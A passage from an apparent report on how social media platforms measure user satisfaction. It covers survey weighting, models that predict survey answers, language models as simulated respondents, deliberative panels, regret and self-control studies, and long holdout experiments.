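The invented platform shows how much the third assumption matters. Weighting by activity moved its estimate only from 72% to 71%, because activity doesn't predict satisfaction well enough. Suppose richer data let the platform divide users into two groups, one 90% satisfied and the other 10%. Weighting the answers to match the groups' true sizes would lower the estimate to 62%, removing nearly two-thirds of the error. The rest would remain because satisfied users answer more often even within each group.

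Some methods don't try to find a single correct set of weights. *Addressing Correlated Latent Exogenous Variables in Debiased Recommender Systems* describes one that allows for a range of possible chances that each user answers, and trains the model to do well under the worst case in that range. This is safer when hidden factors affect who answers, but someone still has to decide how wide the range should be.

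### The Xbox polls

Weighting can work very well when the platform knows the relevant facts about respondents. In the 45 days before the 2012 US presidential election, 345,858 people answered polls on the Xbox gaming platform. Men made up 93% of them but only 47% of voters, and 65% were under 30, compared with 19% of voters. Before weighting, the answers pointed to a landslide for Mitt Romney, who lost.

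Wang, Rothschild and colleagues (2015), in *Forecasting elections with non-representative polls*, corrected these answers with a method called multilevel regression and poststratification. It has three steps:

1. Divide the population into small cells. They used every combination of sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and vote in the 2008 election, which makes 176,256 cells.
2. Estimate support for each candidate in every cell. With about two respondents per cell on average, simple averages would be useless. A statistical model instead draws on similar cells. If the only two people in a cell both support Barack Obama, the model doesn't conclude that everyone like them does, but moves its estimate some way towards those for people of the same age, state, party and so on.
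3. Average the cells according to their size in the real electorate, which Wang and colleagues took from exit polls in 2008.

As a formula, the last step is:

estimate = Σ(N × y) / ΣN

Here N is the number of voters in a cell, y is the estimated support in that cell, and Σ means the sum over all cells. On the day before the election, the estimate was within 0.6 percentage points of the result. For the individual states and Washington, DC, the average error was 2.5 points.

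Wang and colleagues had to assume that the Xbox respondents in each cell were like a random draw from all voters in that cell. This was believable because the cells included party and past vote, which predict how somebody will vote far better than age or sex does. The Census vaccine survey could balance education and race, but it had no comparable information to weight by, such as trust in doctors or past flu jabs, which might have explained why vaccinated people were more willing to respond.

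Knowing respondents' party also helped to separate changes of opinion from changes in who was answering. Gelman, a statistician who worked on the Xbox study, has found that people respond to polls more readily when their candidate is doing well, which makes small shifts in opinion look like large swings. When Rothschild, Goel and colleagues (2014) adjusted the Xbox data for party, they found that most of the apparent movement came from changes in who responded. Satisfaction scores on a platform could similarly shift after a popular new feature or a scandal because different users choose to answer.

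Unlike the Xbox researchers, a platform doesn't need an exit poll to find the size of each cell, because it can count its users by country, activity, account age and past use of controls. But it lacks a fact about every user that predicts satisfaction as well as past votes predict future ones. An earlier survey answer might do so, but only for people who have answered before. A platform also has no election result to check its estimate against.

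### Asking fewer people more carefully

A platform could build its own benchmark, modeled on the Axios-Ipsos panel. It would pick perhaps 1,000 users at random, including people who rarely open the app and some who have recently left. It would try hard to get an answer from each by sending reminders, paying them, and contacting them by email as well as in the feed.

Suppose that 600 of the 1,000 people surveyed reply and 56% of them are satisfied. The true figure for all 1,000 must then lie between 34%, if none of the other 400 are satisfied, and 74%, if all of them are, though these extremes are unlikely. For the in-feed survey, with 312 answers from 10,000 people, the same calculation gives a range from 2% to 99%. A higher response rate limits how wrong the result can be, whatever people's reasons for not answering.

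The company could then compare the two surveys. If the careful one gives 56% and the in-feed one gives 72%, the company can roughly estimate how strongly satisfaction affects who answers in the feed. Meng suggests using past correlations of this kind as a guide to future surveys. A platform could repeat the exercise once or twice a year, and after any change to how its surveys look or when they appear, because each change may bring in different people.

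A thousand answers from a carefully drawn sample are too few to train a model that ranks billions of posts, so a platform still needs the large, biased stream of answers from the feed. It could use the sample to check how far to trust those answers, and for which groups of users the weights fail to correct the bias. Meta, Google and TikTok have all described corrections for nonresponse in their own surveys, but none of them mentions a benchmark of this kind in those descriptions.

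## Extending a sample's answers to everyone else

Even if a platform corrects well for who answers its surveys, it still has no answers about nearly everything it shows. Li, He and colleagues (2026), most of them engineers at the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou, describe this problem in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*. Kuaishou asks a question on about 0.5% of video views, and people answer fewer than 2% of the questions, which gives less than one answer per 10,000 views.

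A platform can train a model to predict, from a sample's answers, what each user would have said about each item, or it can ask a small group of people to agree on a rule and then apply that rule to everyone. KGI accepts both methods for users who have given no explicit evidence of what they want.

### How Facebook predicts interest in Reels

In January 2026 Meta described its User True Interest Survey model, which predicts how well a short video on Facebook Reels matches a viewer's interests. Meta builds and uses it in these steps:

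1. In random viewing sessions, Facebook asks people how well a video matches their interests, on a scale from 1 to 5, and it weights the answers.
2. It reduces each answer to yes or no. This removes some noise, since two people with the same level of interest may choose different numbers, but it also erases the difference between a fair match and a perfect one.
3. It trains a small model on these answers. The inputs are predictions that Facebook's main ranking model already makes about the user and the video, plus some extra data on the user's behaviour and the video's content.
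4. For any user and any video, the small model then gives the probability of a yes.

Facebook collects only thousands of answers a day, too few to teach a model about every user and video from scratch. The main model has already learned from a far larger record of behaviour, so the small model only has to learn which combinations of the main model's predictions tend to go with a yes.

The probability is another input to the value model, where it modestly raises a video's score or lowers it. Meta also uses the predictions earlier, in candidate generation. They help rebuild each user's profile of interests, which the system uses to find matching videos, and Meta trains other search models to reproduce the predictions.

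Meta compared the model with the hand-written rule it had used before to guess people's interests.

| Measure | What it means | Old rule | Survey model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all predictions that were right | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Precision | Of the videos predicted to match, the share that users said did | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall | Of the videos that users said matched, the share the method found | 45.4% | 66.1% |

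These figures imply that about 39% of the videos matched the viewer's interests. Predicting "no match" every time would have been right about 61% of the time, slightly more often than the old rule. Of 1,000 answers, about 393 would be matches. The old rule would find 178 of them and the survey model 260, but the survey model would also wrongly label about 151 videos as matches.

The improvement is real but starts from a low base. The comparison also doesn't show how much the survey answers add to the main model's engagement predictions, which would have been a stronger baseline than the old rule.

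Meta then ran a live test on more than 10 million users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ones fell by 6.84%. If 39% of ratings had been high before the change, a 5.4% rise would bring the share to about 41%, or two more well-matched videos in every hundred. Total engagement rose by 5.2%, and violations of Facebook's content rules fell by 0.34%. Meta says that retention also improved, but gives no figure.

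Facebook judged the test by the same question it had used to train the model. The result is good evidence that Facebook can raise users' answers to a question by predicting them. Whether that makes users better off depends on the question, and this one asks about tastes they already have.

### Earlier models at YouTube and Google

Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2019 paper, *Recommending What Video to Watch Next*, as documenting that YouTube predicted survey answers with a neural network and used the predictions in ranking. In 2021 YouTube said it had trained a model to predict "potential survey responses for everyone". It tested the model's predictions against real answers kept out of the training data. This test catches a model that has only memorised its examples, but the held-back answers still come from people who answer surveys.

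*Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction* (Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google model for a large, unnamed platform. The method changes the training goal instead of adding a term to the ranking formula. The recommender learns by trial and reward, and the reward for suggesting an item is the engagement it produced multiplied by the predicted chance that the user found it satisfying.

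Multiplying watch time by the predicted chance of satisfaction didn't penalize unsatisfying videos enough. Suppose people watch one video for 10 minutes, with a 0.9 chance of satisfaction, and another for 14 minutes, with a 0.7 chance. The rewards are 9.0 and 9.8, so the less satisfying video gets the higher reward. The engineers so set the reward to zero whenever the predicted chance was below 0.75. With this threshold, satisfying engagement rose significantly in a live test, while multiplication alone only reduced unsatisfying engagement.

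The test ran for over a month. Five-star answers rose by 0.48%, and one- and two-star answers fell by 1.89%. Likes rose by 0.53% and dismissals fell by 3.03%, which is useful confirmation because the satisfaction model had not used either. The main measure of success was less independent because it relied on a second model's predictions of satisfaction, though that model had a different design and inputs. The engineers used these predictions because real answers were so scarce.

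Kuaishou's ranking model learns continuously from both behaviour and survey answers, and its engineers worried that the behavioural data would overwhelm the survey answers. They gave the survey answers a separate set of parameters that behavioural data could not overwrite. A further training step then pushes the main model to rank videos in the order the survey answers suggest.

In a seven-day test in two parts of the app, "satisfied" answers rose by 0.9% and 0.5%, and "dissatisfied" ones fell by 0.7% and 1.1%. But the question appears only after someone has watched seven seconds or half of the video. A video that most people skip right away will therefore get few answers, all from people who kept watching.

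### What a weak prediction can do

These models are often wrong about individual answers. One platform at the 2024 workshop reported a typical correlation of around 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, though it said better results were possible in some cases.

A correlation of 0.2 can still improve a feed. Assume that predictions and true ratings follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and that the platform shows the tenth of items with the highest predictions. The top tenth of a bell curve lies on average 1.755 standard deviations above the middle. The true ratings of the chosen items are therefore, on average,

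0.2 × 1.755 ≈ 0.35 standard deviations above the mean.

The same assumptions give these results:

| | By chance | With a correlation of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen items that are better than average for the user | 50% | 64% |
| Chosen items that belong in the user's true top tenth | 10% | 17% |
| Correct guesses about which of two random items the user prefers | 50% | 56% |

Someone who sees 100 videos would get about 64 better-than-average ones instead of 50. But the prediction reveals very little about her view of any particular video, since it accounts for only 4% of the variation in ratings (0.2 squared) and reduces the typical error of a guess by just 2%.

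The average may also hide large differences between people. If the correlation were 0.4 for half the users and zero for the rest, the first group would gain 0.70 standard deviations and the second nothing, but the platform's overall figure would look much the same.

More seriously, the calculation works for a feed only if the predictions distinguish between items for the same user. A model can also score well by learning that some people rate everything highly, which helps predict answers but doesn't help decide what to show one of those people first. This seems to happen in practice. When Christakopoulou and colleagues gave Google's model only the user's history and context, it predicted answers as well as when it had only information about the item.

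Platforms rarely have several survey answers from the same person, so they can seldom measure accuracy separately for each user. TikTok had this problem, so Yu and colleagues checked how well their survey model ordered videos for each user by comparing the order with likes, shares, reports and dislikes. This check relies partly on engagement, which the model was meant to improve on.

Facebook's model appears to do better than the workshop figure of 0.2. Its published accuracy, precision and recall imply a correlation of about 0.41 between its yes-or-no predictions and the answers, up from 0.14 for the old rule. The comparison is rough because the questions and scales differ. Facebook's figure also mixes differences between users with differences between videos.

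### Objections to predicted answers

Critics can fairly object that these predictions still rely on engagement. Facebook's survey model learns mostly from the predictions of the main model, which learned from behaviour. Two videos with identical inputs get the same score, even if viewers would be glad to have seen one and regret seeing the other.

Survey answers can change how a platform interprets behaviour. YouTube gave the example of someone who shares every video she watches, including those she rates one or two stars. Her ratings show that sharing a video doesn't mean she liked it, so the system can give her shares less weight. Survey answers could also help a platform interpret combinations of signals, such as a long viewing time with a low chance of a like. In Google's data from more than two million surveyed interactions, videos that people had watched to the same point received very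 different ratings, so surveys could add a lot to what a platform learns from viewing time.

A model can also use inputs other than engagement. In Google's tests, an item's identity predicted ratings better than the time a person had spent on it, and the two together did better still. But a model cannot recover a reason that leaves no trace in its inputs. For example, if a viewer values a flood report because it mentions her mother's road, the model cannot distinguish her from other viewers of flood reports.

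Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that the accuracy of a single survey model could also vary by topic, such as cats and politics, or by group of users. A good average could hide poor predictions about politics, where engagement ranking served Twitter's users worst. The platforms suggested collecting extra answers where the model is weak, which is practical if a company already measures accuracy by topic and country. The problem is not universal, since internal Facebook documents from 2019 reported that models of comment quality "performed well" in languages other than English.

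People with short histories are harder to serve, and Meta lists improving this as future work. The model has little data about a newcomer, so its prediction will be close to the one for the average user. A platform could survey such people more often and use their answers directly, since Bakhshi and colleagues found answers most informative for users with little history.

The last objection concerns minorities. Suppose that 80% of users enjoy prank videos 70% of the time, and the other 20% enjoy them only 10% of the time. If nothing in the data separates the two groups, the best single prediction for everyone is

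0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 10% = 58%.

The model would pass a common test of reliability because 58% of all answers would be positive, as predicted. But it would recommend pranks to the fifth of users who mostly dislike them. Adding more answers from the same population would not help, because the model would still have no information about whose answers apply to whom.

Personalised models are partly meant to solve this problem, and with enough history they often can. Meta reports that its survey model led to more niche videos and fewer generic popular ones, whereas a model that applied the majority's taste to everyone would do the opposite. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether the users who had been getting the wrong videos now get better ones. A company could check by comparing survey ratings from groups with unusual tastes before and after the change.

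### Correcting an average

A biased model can still help to measure how users feel overall, provided that a sample of real answers is available to correct it. The method is called prediction-powered inference, and Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced it in a paper of that name. It combines predictions for everyone with answers from a random sample:

estimate = average prediction for everyone + average of (answer − prediction) in the sample

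Suppose a model predicts that 70% of a platform's users are satisfied. The company then surveys 1,000 users chosen at random, and all of them answer. The model had predicted that 71% of these users were satisfied, but only 58% say they are. The prediction was 13 points too high, so subtracting 13 points from the 70% gives a corrected estimate of 57% for all users.

The survey alone would have given 58%. The estimates differ because the sample happened to include slightly too many people who the model predicted would be satisfied. Predictions for the whole user base can correct some of this chance imbalance, so the method can be more precise than the survey alone.

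How much it helps depends on how well the model predicts. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, give a simple approximation for well-calibrated predictions and a very large population:

equivalent number of answers = n/(1 − R²)

Here n is the number of real answers and R² is the share of variation that the model explains. With a correlation of 0.2, R² is 0.04, so 1,000 answers are worth about 1,042. Wei and Zhu tried the method on 83 questions from two large American surveys. With statistical models, it improved estimates of averages about as much as collecting 7% to 12% more answers would. That could save a polling company some money, but it would add little for a platform that already has millions of answers.

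The larger benefit for a platform is the correction itself, which can be calculated separately for each topic or group. If predictions are 2 points too high for cat videos and 20 points too high for political ones, the platform has learned that its model does worse on political videos. It would need enough real answers about each topic to be sure.

The method has two conditions that platforms could easily break:

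- The sample must represent the users in question, directly or after weighting. If satisfied people answer more readily, the correction will move the estimate towards the wrong figure.
- The model must not have trained on the answers that correct it. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that its errors would then look smaller than they are, and the margin of error would be too narrow. Answers held back from training, like YouTube's, avoid this.

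Even when both conditions hold, the correction applies only to averages. If the company learns that predictions are 13 points too high, it still does not know which users it has misjudged, and subtracting 13 points from every item's score would leave the order of the feed unchanged.

### Language models as respondents

Some researchers have asked language models to answer surveys in place of people. They usually describe a person to the model, for example by age, education and party, and ask what that person would say. An early study by Argyle and colleagues did this with GPT-3, using the backgrounds of real respondents to an American election survey. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) reports that the study's simulated answers had correlations of 0.90 to 0.94 with human ones.

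Later tests have been less favourable. In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025) used four small language models to simulate answers about diet, living standards and the Supreme Court. They prepared the models in several ways, including describing each person's past answers and training on earlier surveys. They then added 100 real answers and applied prediction-powered inference. The ranges below cover the averages for the different methods.

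| Source of the estimate | Average error | Precision, as a number of human answers |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated answers alone | 35–86% | — |
| Simulated answers and 100 human ones, with full weight on the simulation | 7–19% | 57–68 |
| Simulated answers and 100 human ones, with an adjusted weight | 3–5% | 101–107 |

Giving the simulation full weight made the results less precise than using the 100 human answers alone, because poor predictions add noise. The adjusted version, from *PPI++* (2023), relies on predictions less when they are inaccurate. With it, the best method made results from 100 people's answers about as precise as results from 107 people's answers without the simulation.

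Krsteski and colleagues also found that a researcher who can collect only a few human answers should use most of them to correct the estimate rather than to train the simulator.

The models in that test were small and are now old, but later evidence is similar. In Wei and Zhu's November 2026 study, language models improved the estimates less than ordinary statistical models trained on earlier survey answers did. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) found that a language model's answers bunched towards the centre of the scale, whereas people often agree or disagree strongly. Using such answers for a feed would hide the strong reactions that matter most.

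Simulated answers are better for some questions than for others. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) compares asking whether people would pay $4 more for an oat-milk latte with asking whether the government should ban gas stoves. A language model may capture differences between people on the first question but give uniform or misleading answers to the second. A survey could then assign more of its human respondents to the second question. But nobody knows which questions the model handles badly until some people have answered them.

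A platform can use each user's viewing history, not just age and party. A language model using that history might predict survey answers well, but like any other prediction model, it would need to be checked against real answers, because a company that never asked its users could not find out if the predictions were wrong.

### Letting a small group decide for everyone

A platform can make some decisions for all users at once, without a prediction for each person. YouTube has long applied a small group's judgements to all its videos. Evaluators around the world use published guidelines to judge whether a video is, for example, inaccurate, misleading or potentially harmful. Models learn to imitate their decisions, and YouTube lowers the ranking of any video that the models classify as borderline. After it began doing so in 2019, Americans watched 70% less of this content through recommendations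 of videos from channels they did not subscribe to.

These evaluators apply standards that YouTube wrote. *PrefRec* (2022), a research proposal, would give a group more influence over the recommender's goal. People such as crowdworkers compare records of how users behaved over time, and a model turns their preferences into a single reward that the recommender is trained to maximize. Everyone's feed would then reflect what the group considered a good pattern of use. But the aim is long-term engagement, and a stranger can't know from an activity log whether the user was happy with how she spent her time.

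In a deliberative panel, a group of people helps write the rules. An organiser recruits them at random or to match the population, gives them balanced background material and has them discuss the options in small groups. Participants usually question experts too, and answer the same survey before and after the panel. The result is an estimate of what the public would think if it had the time and information to consider an issue. This is closer to KGI's idea of a preference formed on reflection than a one-tap survey is.

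Meta has run several Community Forums with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. The first large one, in December 2022, brought together more than 6,000 people from 32 countries to discuss bullying and harassment in virtual reality. They considered how far the company should intervene in closed virtual spaces, where protecting members can conflict with their privacy. In another forum, in October 2023, about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how AI chatbots should behave. Majorities accepted that a chatbot could use past conversations to improve its answers, as long as users knew about it.

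Both questions need one answer for everyone. If a company allows recording in a virtual room to deter harassment, the recording affects everyone there, so each person can't have a separate rule. Meta chose the topics and kept the final say, and neither forum decided how to rank a feed.

In Collective Constitutional AI, a 2023 project by the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project, about 1,000 Americans proposed rules for a chatbot's behaviour and voted on one another's suggestions online. The organisers turned the most widely supported ones into a written "constitution" and trained a language model to follow it. About half of the constitution's ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own rules. The model was about as capable as one trained on Anthropic's rules and showed less social bias in tests.

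Participants voted without the long discussions of a Community Forum, so this was closer to a large structured poll. Its method of choosing rules is still useful for panels, because it protected smaller groups. The software sorted voters into groups with similar opinions and favoured statements that every group supported. In simplified form, a statement's score is the share who agree in one group multiplied by the share who agree in the other. Suppose there are 800 people in one group and 200 in the other:

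| | Agree in the large group | Agree in the small group | Agree overall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 90% | 20% | 76% | 0.18 |
| Rule B | 72% | 70% | 72% | 0.50 |

A simple majority vote would favour rule A, which most of the small group rejects. Multiplying the shares favours rule B. But this method leaves the hardest questions unanswered. In the 2023 project, the two groups disagreed about whether a chatbot should put the common good above individual rights, and such statements stayed out of the constitution.

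A platform could use panels to decide many shared ranking rules, such as whether false medical claims should rank lower even when some users want to see them, how long a typed request should last, and which should count for more when someone mutes a topic and later watches a video about it. Before voting, panel members could compare real feeds ranked in different ways, which would be more informative than debating the weights in a formula.

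Even a perfectly representative panel could not determine what each user wants. If 60% of its members wanted less politics in their feeds, a rule that reduced it for everyone would be wrong for 40% of users. More discussion would not fix this, because people can be equally well informed and still want different things. Even a modest prediction model would do better than this rule if it guessed correctly for more than 60% of users, and a prompt that let each person choose would do better still among those who answered it.

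Extrapolating from a panel is also difficult because a random panel represents other users when it first meets, but by the end its members have learned things that the others have not. If they change their minds, a company has to explain to everyone else why it is following a view that most users do not yet hold. This is easier to justify for a default that people can switch off than for a mandatory rule. For instance, a panel could reasonably decide that new users should start with less political content, while letting anyone who wants more ask for it.

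## Regret surveys and long experiments as checks

Users may give more favorable answers in surveys about single videos without being glad, months later, that they spent time on the platform. To find out whether they are glad, researchers have looked at surveys about regret, people's attempts to limit their own use, surveys not run by platforms, and long experiments.

### Regret and self-control

A person feels regret when she looks back and wishes she had done something else. A self-control problem is a gap between what she plans and what she then does. In *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) describe it as intending to use something less in future but struggling to follow through when the time comes. Regret and self-control problems can occur separately, since someone who never plans her evenings can still regret one, and someone who exceeds her own time limit may not mind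 afterwards.

In 2024, the Harris Poll, an American polling company, measured an especially broad kind of regret by asking a nationally representative sample of 1,006 Americans aged 18 to 27 whether they wished various products had never been invented. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and Will Johnson, the company's chief executive, reported the results in an opinion article, The Salt Lake Tribune's *What does Gen Z really think about social media?* (2024).

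| Product | Wished it had never been invented |
|---|---|
| YouTube | 15% |
| Netflix | 17% |
| The internet | 17% |
| Messaging apps | 19% |
| Smartphones | 21% |
| Instagram | 34% |
| Facebook | 37% |
| Snapchat | 43% |
| TikTok | 47% |
| X | 50% |

The poll can't show that ranking is what people regret, because YouTube and Netflix both recommend videos to each user and have two of the lowest figures in the table. Haidt and Johnson nevertheless suggest that people would feel far less regret if phones offered messages, films and useful videos without recommendation algorithms intended to hook them. In the same poll, 52% of respondents said social media had benefited their lives, and 29% said it had hurt them.

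Newer surveys ask about time instead. *About half of Americans say they spend too much time* (Anderson, 2026) reports that in May and June 2026, 53% of American adults said they spent too much time on their smartphone and 36% said the amount was about right. The share saying "too much" was 70% among adults under 30 and 25% among those 65 and over. These figures cover all phone use, including maps and messages.

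Teenagers give lower figures for single apps. Gallagher (2026), in *The Top 3 Teen Apps*, reports from a Pew Research Center study that 28% of teenagers on TikTok thought they spent too much time there, while 44% of parents thought so of their own teenager. The teenagers' figure is the relevant one for learning what users themselves want, although teenagers may underestimate the problem.

### What people regret

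Although KGI counts widespread regret against a design, whether a better feed would help depends on what people regret:

| Object of regret | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The product's existence | "I wish nobody had Snapchat" | An agreement or rule that covers everyone |
| The time spent | "I meant to stop at ten o'clock" | A daily limit, or a feed that ends |
| The posts seen | "I wish I hadn't watched those fights" | Different ranking |

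The Harris question is about the product's existence. Suppose everyone in Maya's year at college uses Snapchat. She can sincerely wish that it had never existed and still decide, after careful thought, to keep using it, because if she alone left, she would miss her friends' plans. Haidt and Johnson also point out that people who stay away miss information, trends and gossip. Maya's answer would be the same even if Snapchat ranked her feed exactly as she wanted.

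People can also wish that a product they don't use had never been invented. In a separate survey, The Harris Poll asked American parents which products they wished had never been invented when they thought about their child's experience growing up. 63% wished this about TikTok and 62% about X. These answers are judgements about children's lives and don't show what the parents want from their own feeds.

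Regret about time is closer to a user's own long-term preferences, but it doesn't necessarily mean that she wants different posts. In YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, 46% of Americans preferred chronological feeds and 26% preferred algorithmic ones. Among the heaviest users of social media, 38% preferred chronological feeds and 44% preferred algorithmic ones. Some of those heavy users probably want to spend less time on the feed they already have. Pew and YouGov questioned different people, so we can't tell from their figures how many hold both views. A survey could find out by asking the same people whether they want to spend less time on social media and whether they want to see different posts.

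### Letting people limit themselves

Questions about regret rely on memory, and some people may say "too much" because it sounds responsible. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022), in *Digital Addiction*, looked instead at what people did when they had the means to restrain themselves. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook advertisements. Each installed an Android app that recorded time spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The experiment had two randomly assigned treatments:

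- For three weeks, some people earned $2.50 for every hour by which they reduced their use.
- Some people could set a daily time limit for each app. A new limit took effect the next day, and the app locked once the time ran out.

The payments cut use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after they ended, the people who had received them were still spending 12 minutes a day less on these apps than the control group. Using less for a while evidently made it easier to use less later, which economists call habit formation.

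The limits are better evidence of self-control problems. Nobody earned anything by setting one, yet 89% of the people who had the feature used it. Average use in that group fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. People were also willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the feature for three more weeks, which someone who always stuck to her plans would have little reason to do.

Allcott and colleagues use both treatments and an economic model to estimate that self-control problems, made worse by habit, accounted for 31% of social media use, or an average of 48 minutes a day. The figure was under 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and over 100 minutes for 13%.

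The participants did not represent all American adults, but the estimate rose when Allcott and colleagues weighted the sample to match the population. The data also predate the spread of short videos across most of these apps. Finally, the researchers guided people through setting limits that matched the amount of use they had called ideal, and they think the feature would have had a smaller effect without this help. That fits how few people use feed controls they have to find themselves.

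An app can still be valuable to people who use it for longer than they planned. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cost American users a total of about $20 billion a year. Estimates of a single platform's value to its users range from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year.

The experiment measured how long people stayed, not what they saw, so it cannot show whether one feed serves them better than another. A platform could adapt the method by asking a random sample of users how long they plan to spend in the app, then comparing their plans with their actual use under two versions of the ranking. Suppose people plan to spend 40 minutes a day with either version but actually spend 50 with the old one and 60 with the new one. The new feed looks better by time spent, but it doubles the time people spend beyond their plans, from 10 minutes to 20. If people with the new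 feed had planned to spend 50 minutes, the 10 minutes it added would have been time they wanted to spend.

### Surveys about the whole experience

User-level surveys can record experiences that don't come from any single post. For example, someone may find each of twenty unkind comments tolerable and still feel bullied at the end of the week. By 2020 Meta was using one such survey, TRIPS ("tracking reach of integrity problems survey"), to ask Facebook and Instagram users what they had encountered in the past seven days, including bullying, nudity, misinformation, impersonation and links to pages full of ads.

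Cunningham and colleagues explain that such surveys can reveal harassment that automated classifiers miss, because classifiers make mistakes and may define harassment differently from the user. How a remark feels to the user also depends on who makes it and what else is happening in the user's life.

Outsiders have seen little of this material. Meta asked minors about hate speech and unwanted sexual advances in another internal survey, the "Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework". According to Moehring and colleagues, the findings became public only through litigation by state attorneys general.

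The Neely Center at the University of Southern California runs an outside survey, the Neely Social Media Index. It asks about each platform separately. In a version that covers the previous two weeks, the four questions are whether a person has:

- experienced a meaningful connection with others there
- learned something useful or important
- witnessed or experienced something that affected them negatively
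- seen content they consider bad for the world

Regulators collect similar evidence. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, surveys people about their experiences of online services, and Australia's eSafety Commissioner published a survey of Australians' negative experiences online in 2022. Ofcom also reported that fewer than half of social media users find content controls effective.

TRIPS counts problems, so a dull but harmless feed could score well on it. Two of Neely's questions are about benefits, which makes Neely's index a better match for long-term value. But the fourth question, like Facebook's "good for the world" survey, is partly about other people's interests.

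A panel recruited outside the app can include people whom an in-app survey rarely or never reaches, such as someone who deleted the app last month or opens it twice a year. Researchers can also ask the same person the same question about several platforms, and the company has no influence over the wording.

Such panels are small, however. If 10% of a panel of 2,000 people use a platform, their 200 answers have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. The researchers also usually have no record of what each person saw, so they may learn that experiences on a platform have got worse but not whether its ranking was the cause. The two kinds of survey can still check each other. Cunningham and colleagues report that Neely's surveys reproduced many of the results from platforms' internal ones, including bad experiences with political content.

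### Why one month can mislead

A company needs an experiment to learn whether ranking caused a change, and the answer can depend on how long the experiment runs. Facebook kept a random group of users, which it called the "minimal integrity holdout", on a ranking formula with fewer quality terms. Removing the terms against clickbait and "adsfarm" pages had the largest effect.

After one month, these users were more active by most measures, with views of posts, for example, up by about 0.4%. After two years, they were less active than users with the full formula. A company that stopped the experiment after a month would have concluded that fighting clickbait reduced activity, but in the long run it increased activity.

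One plausible reason is that people need time to learn that clickbait disappoints them. They click the headlines at first and only gradually lose interest in the feed. The result of YouTube's test with tabloid-like videos reversed within three months, but Facebook's could have reversed at any point between one month and two years. Both companies measured activity, so these cases show that short-term activity can be a poor guide to long-term activity, but they are weaker evidence about what users wanted.

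### KGI's proposal for year-long holdouts

Moehring and colleagues would require platforms to run long holdout experiments continuously. The proposal works like this:

1. Each year, the platform sets aside a group of users who match the whole user base in characteristics such as age, region and activity. It freezes their version of the product.
2. For at least twelve months, everyone else gets the usual updates. The frozen group gets only changes meant to prevent direct and immediate harm, such as ones that reduce suicidal thoughts.
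3. The platform compares the groups. It checks how many people still use the service daily after one, six and twelve months, asks both groups about their experiences, and measures broader outcomes such as well-being or conflict.
4. It publishes the overall results, and an independent auditor examines the experiment every year.

Companies would have a public reason to avoid updates that raise clicks this quarter but drive people away next year, without having to reveal what each update did.

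The audit matters because a company could make its updates look good by neglecting the frozen version. If engineers stopped retraining the models behind it, the holdout group's feed would get steadily worse, and the updated feed would look better by comparison, even if it hadn't improved. So the auditor would inspect both systems and check who is in each group.

Even an honest comparison needs care, because some users leave during the year. Suppose each group starts with 1,000 people:

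| | Frozen version | Updated version |
|---|---|---|
| Still using the platform after a year | 900 | 800 |
| Satisfied among those who remain | 540 (60%) | 504 (63%) |
| Satisfied users as a share of the original 1,000 | 54% | 50% |

A survey of only the remaining users makes the updates look good, even though the platform has fewer satisfied users than before. KGI's rule that platforms report retention as well as survey answers would let outsiders notice this. The last row counts everyone who left as dissatisfied, which is too harsh because some may have left when they got a new job or moved to another app. It would be fairer to contact the people who left and ask them why.

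Even with an audit, the proposed experiment would only compare this year's product with last year's, so it would find no difference if both served users equally badly. And because it would test a year's updates together, a bad result would not show which one caused it. The company would need separate holdouts for its largest changes, as Facebook had for its quality terms.

### Why satisfaction and well-being barely move

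Long experiments often find no change in the outcomes that matter most. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes typically move broad measures, such as well-being and polarisation, by less than 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. On a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly, 0.05 standard deviations is 2.5 percentage points.

A ranking change is likely to have only a small effect on a person's well-being, which also depends on her health, work and family, because it alters only part of what she sees on one platform. Even the people whom Allcott and colleagues paid to cut their social media use by 39% reported that their well-being improved by only 0.09 standard deviations. The improvement came mainly from better concentration, and their happiness and life satisfaction did not change significantly.

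To detect an effect of d standard deviations, an experiment with two equal groups needs roughly this many answers in each:

answers per group = 15.7/d²

This gives an 80% chance of finding the effect at the usual 5% significance level. The last column below shows how many people a platform would have to ask if only 2% answered, as in Google's surveys.

| Effect (standard deviations) | Answers needed per group | People to ask per group |
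|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1,570 | 78,500 |
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 314,000 |
| 0.02 | 39,250 | about 2 million |
| 0.01 | 157,000 | about 7.9 million |

Detecting an effect half as large requires a sample four times as large, so only very large platforms can measure the smallest effects. Surveying more people would not remove bias from nonresponse.

In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about a major ranking change meant to promote "meaningful social interactions". It found no difference in general well-being between people who got the change and a group held out from it for six months. If the groups were equal in size, the survey could reliably have detected an effect of about 0.018 standard deviations, so any average effect was probably tiny. An internal document from 2020 described measures of sentiment towards Facebook as "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions".

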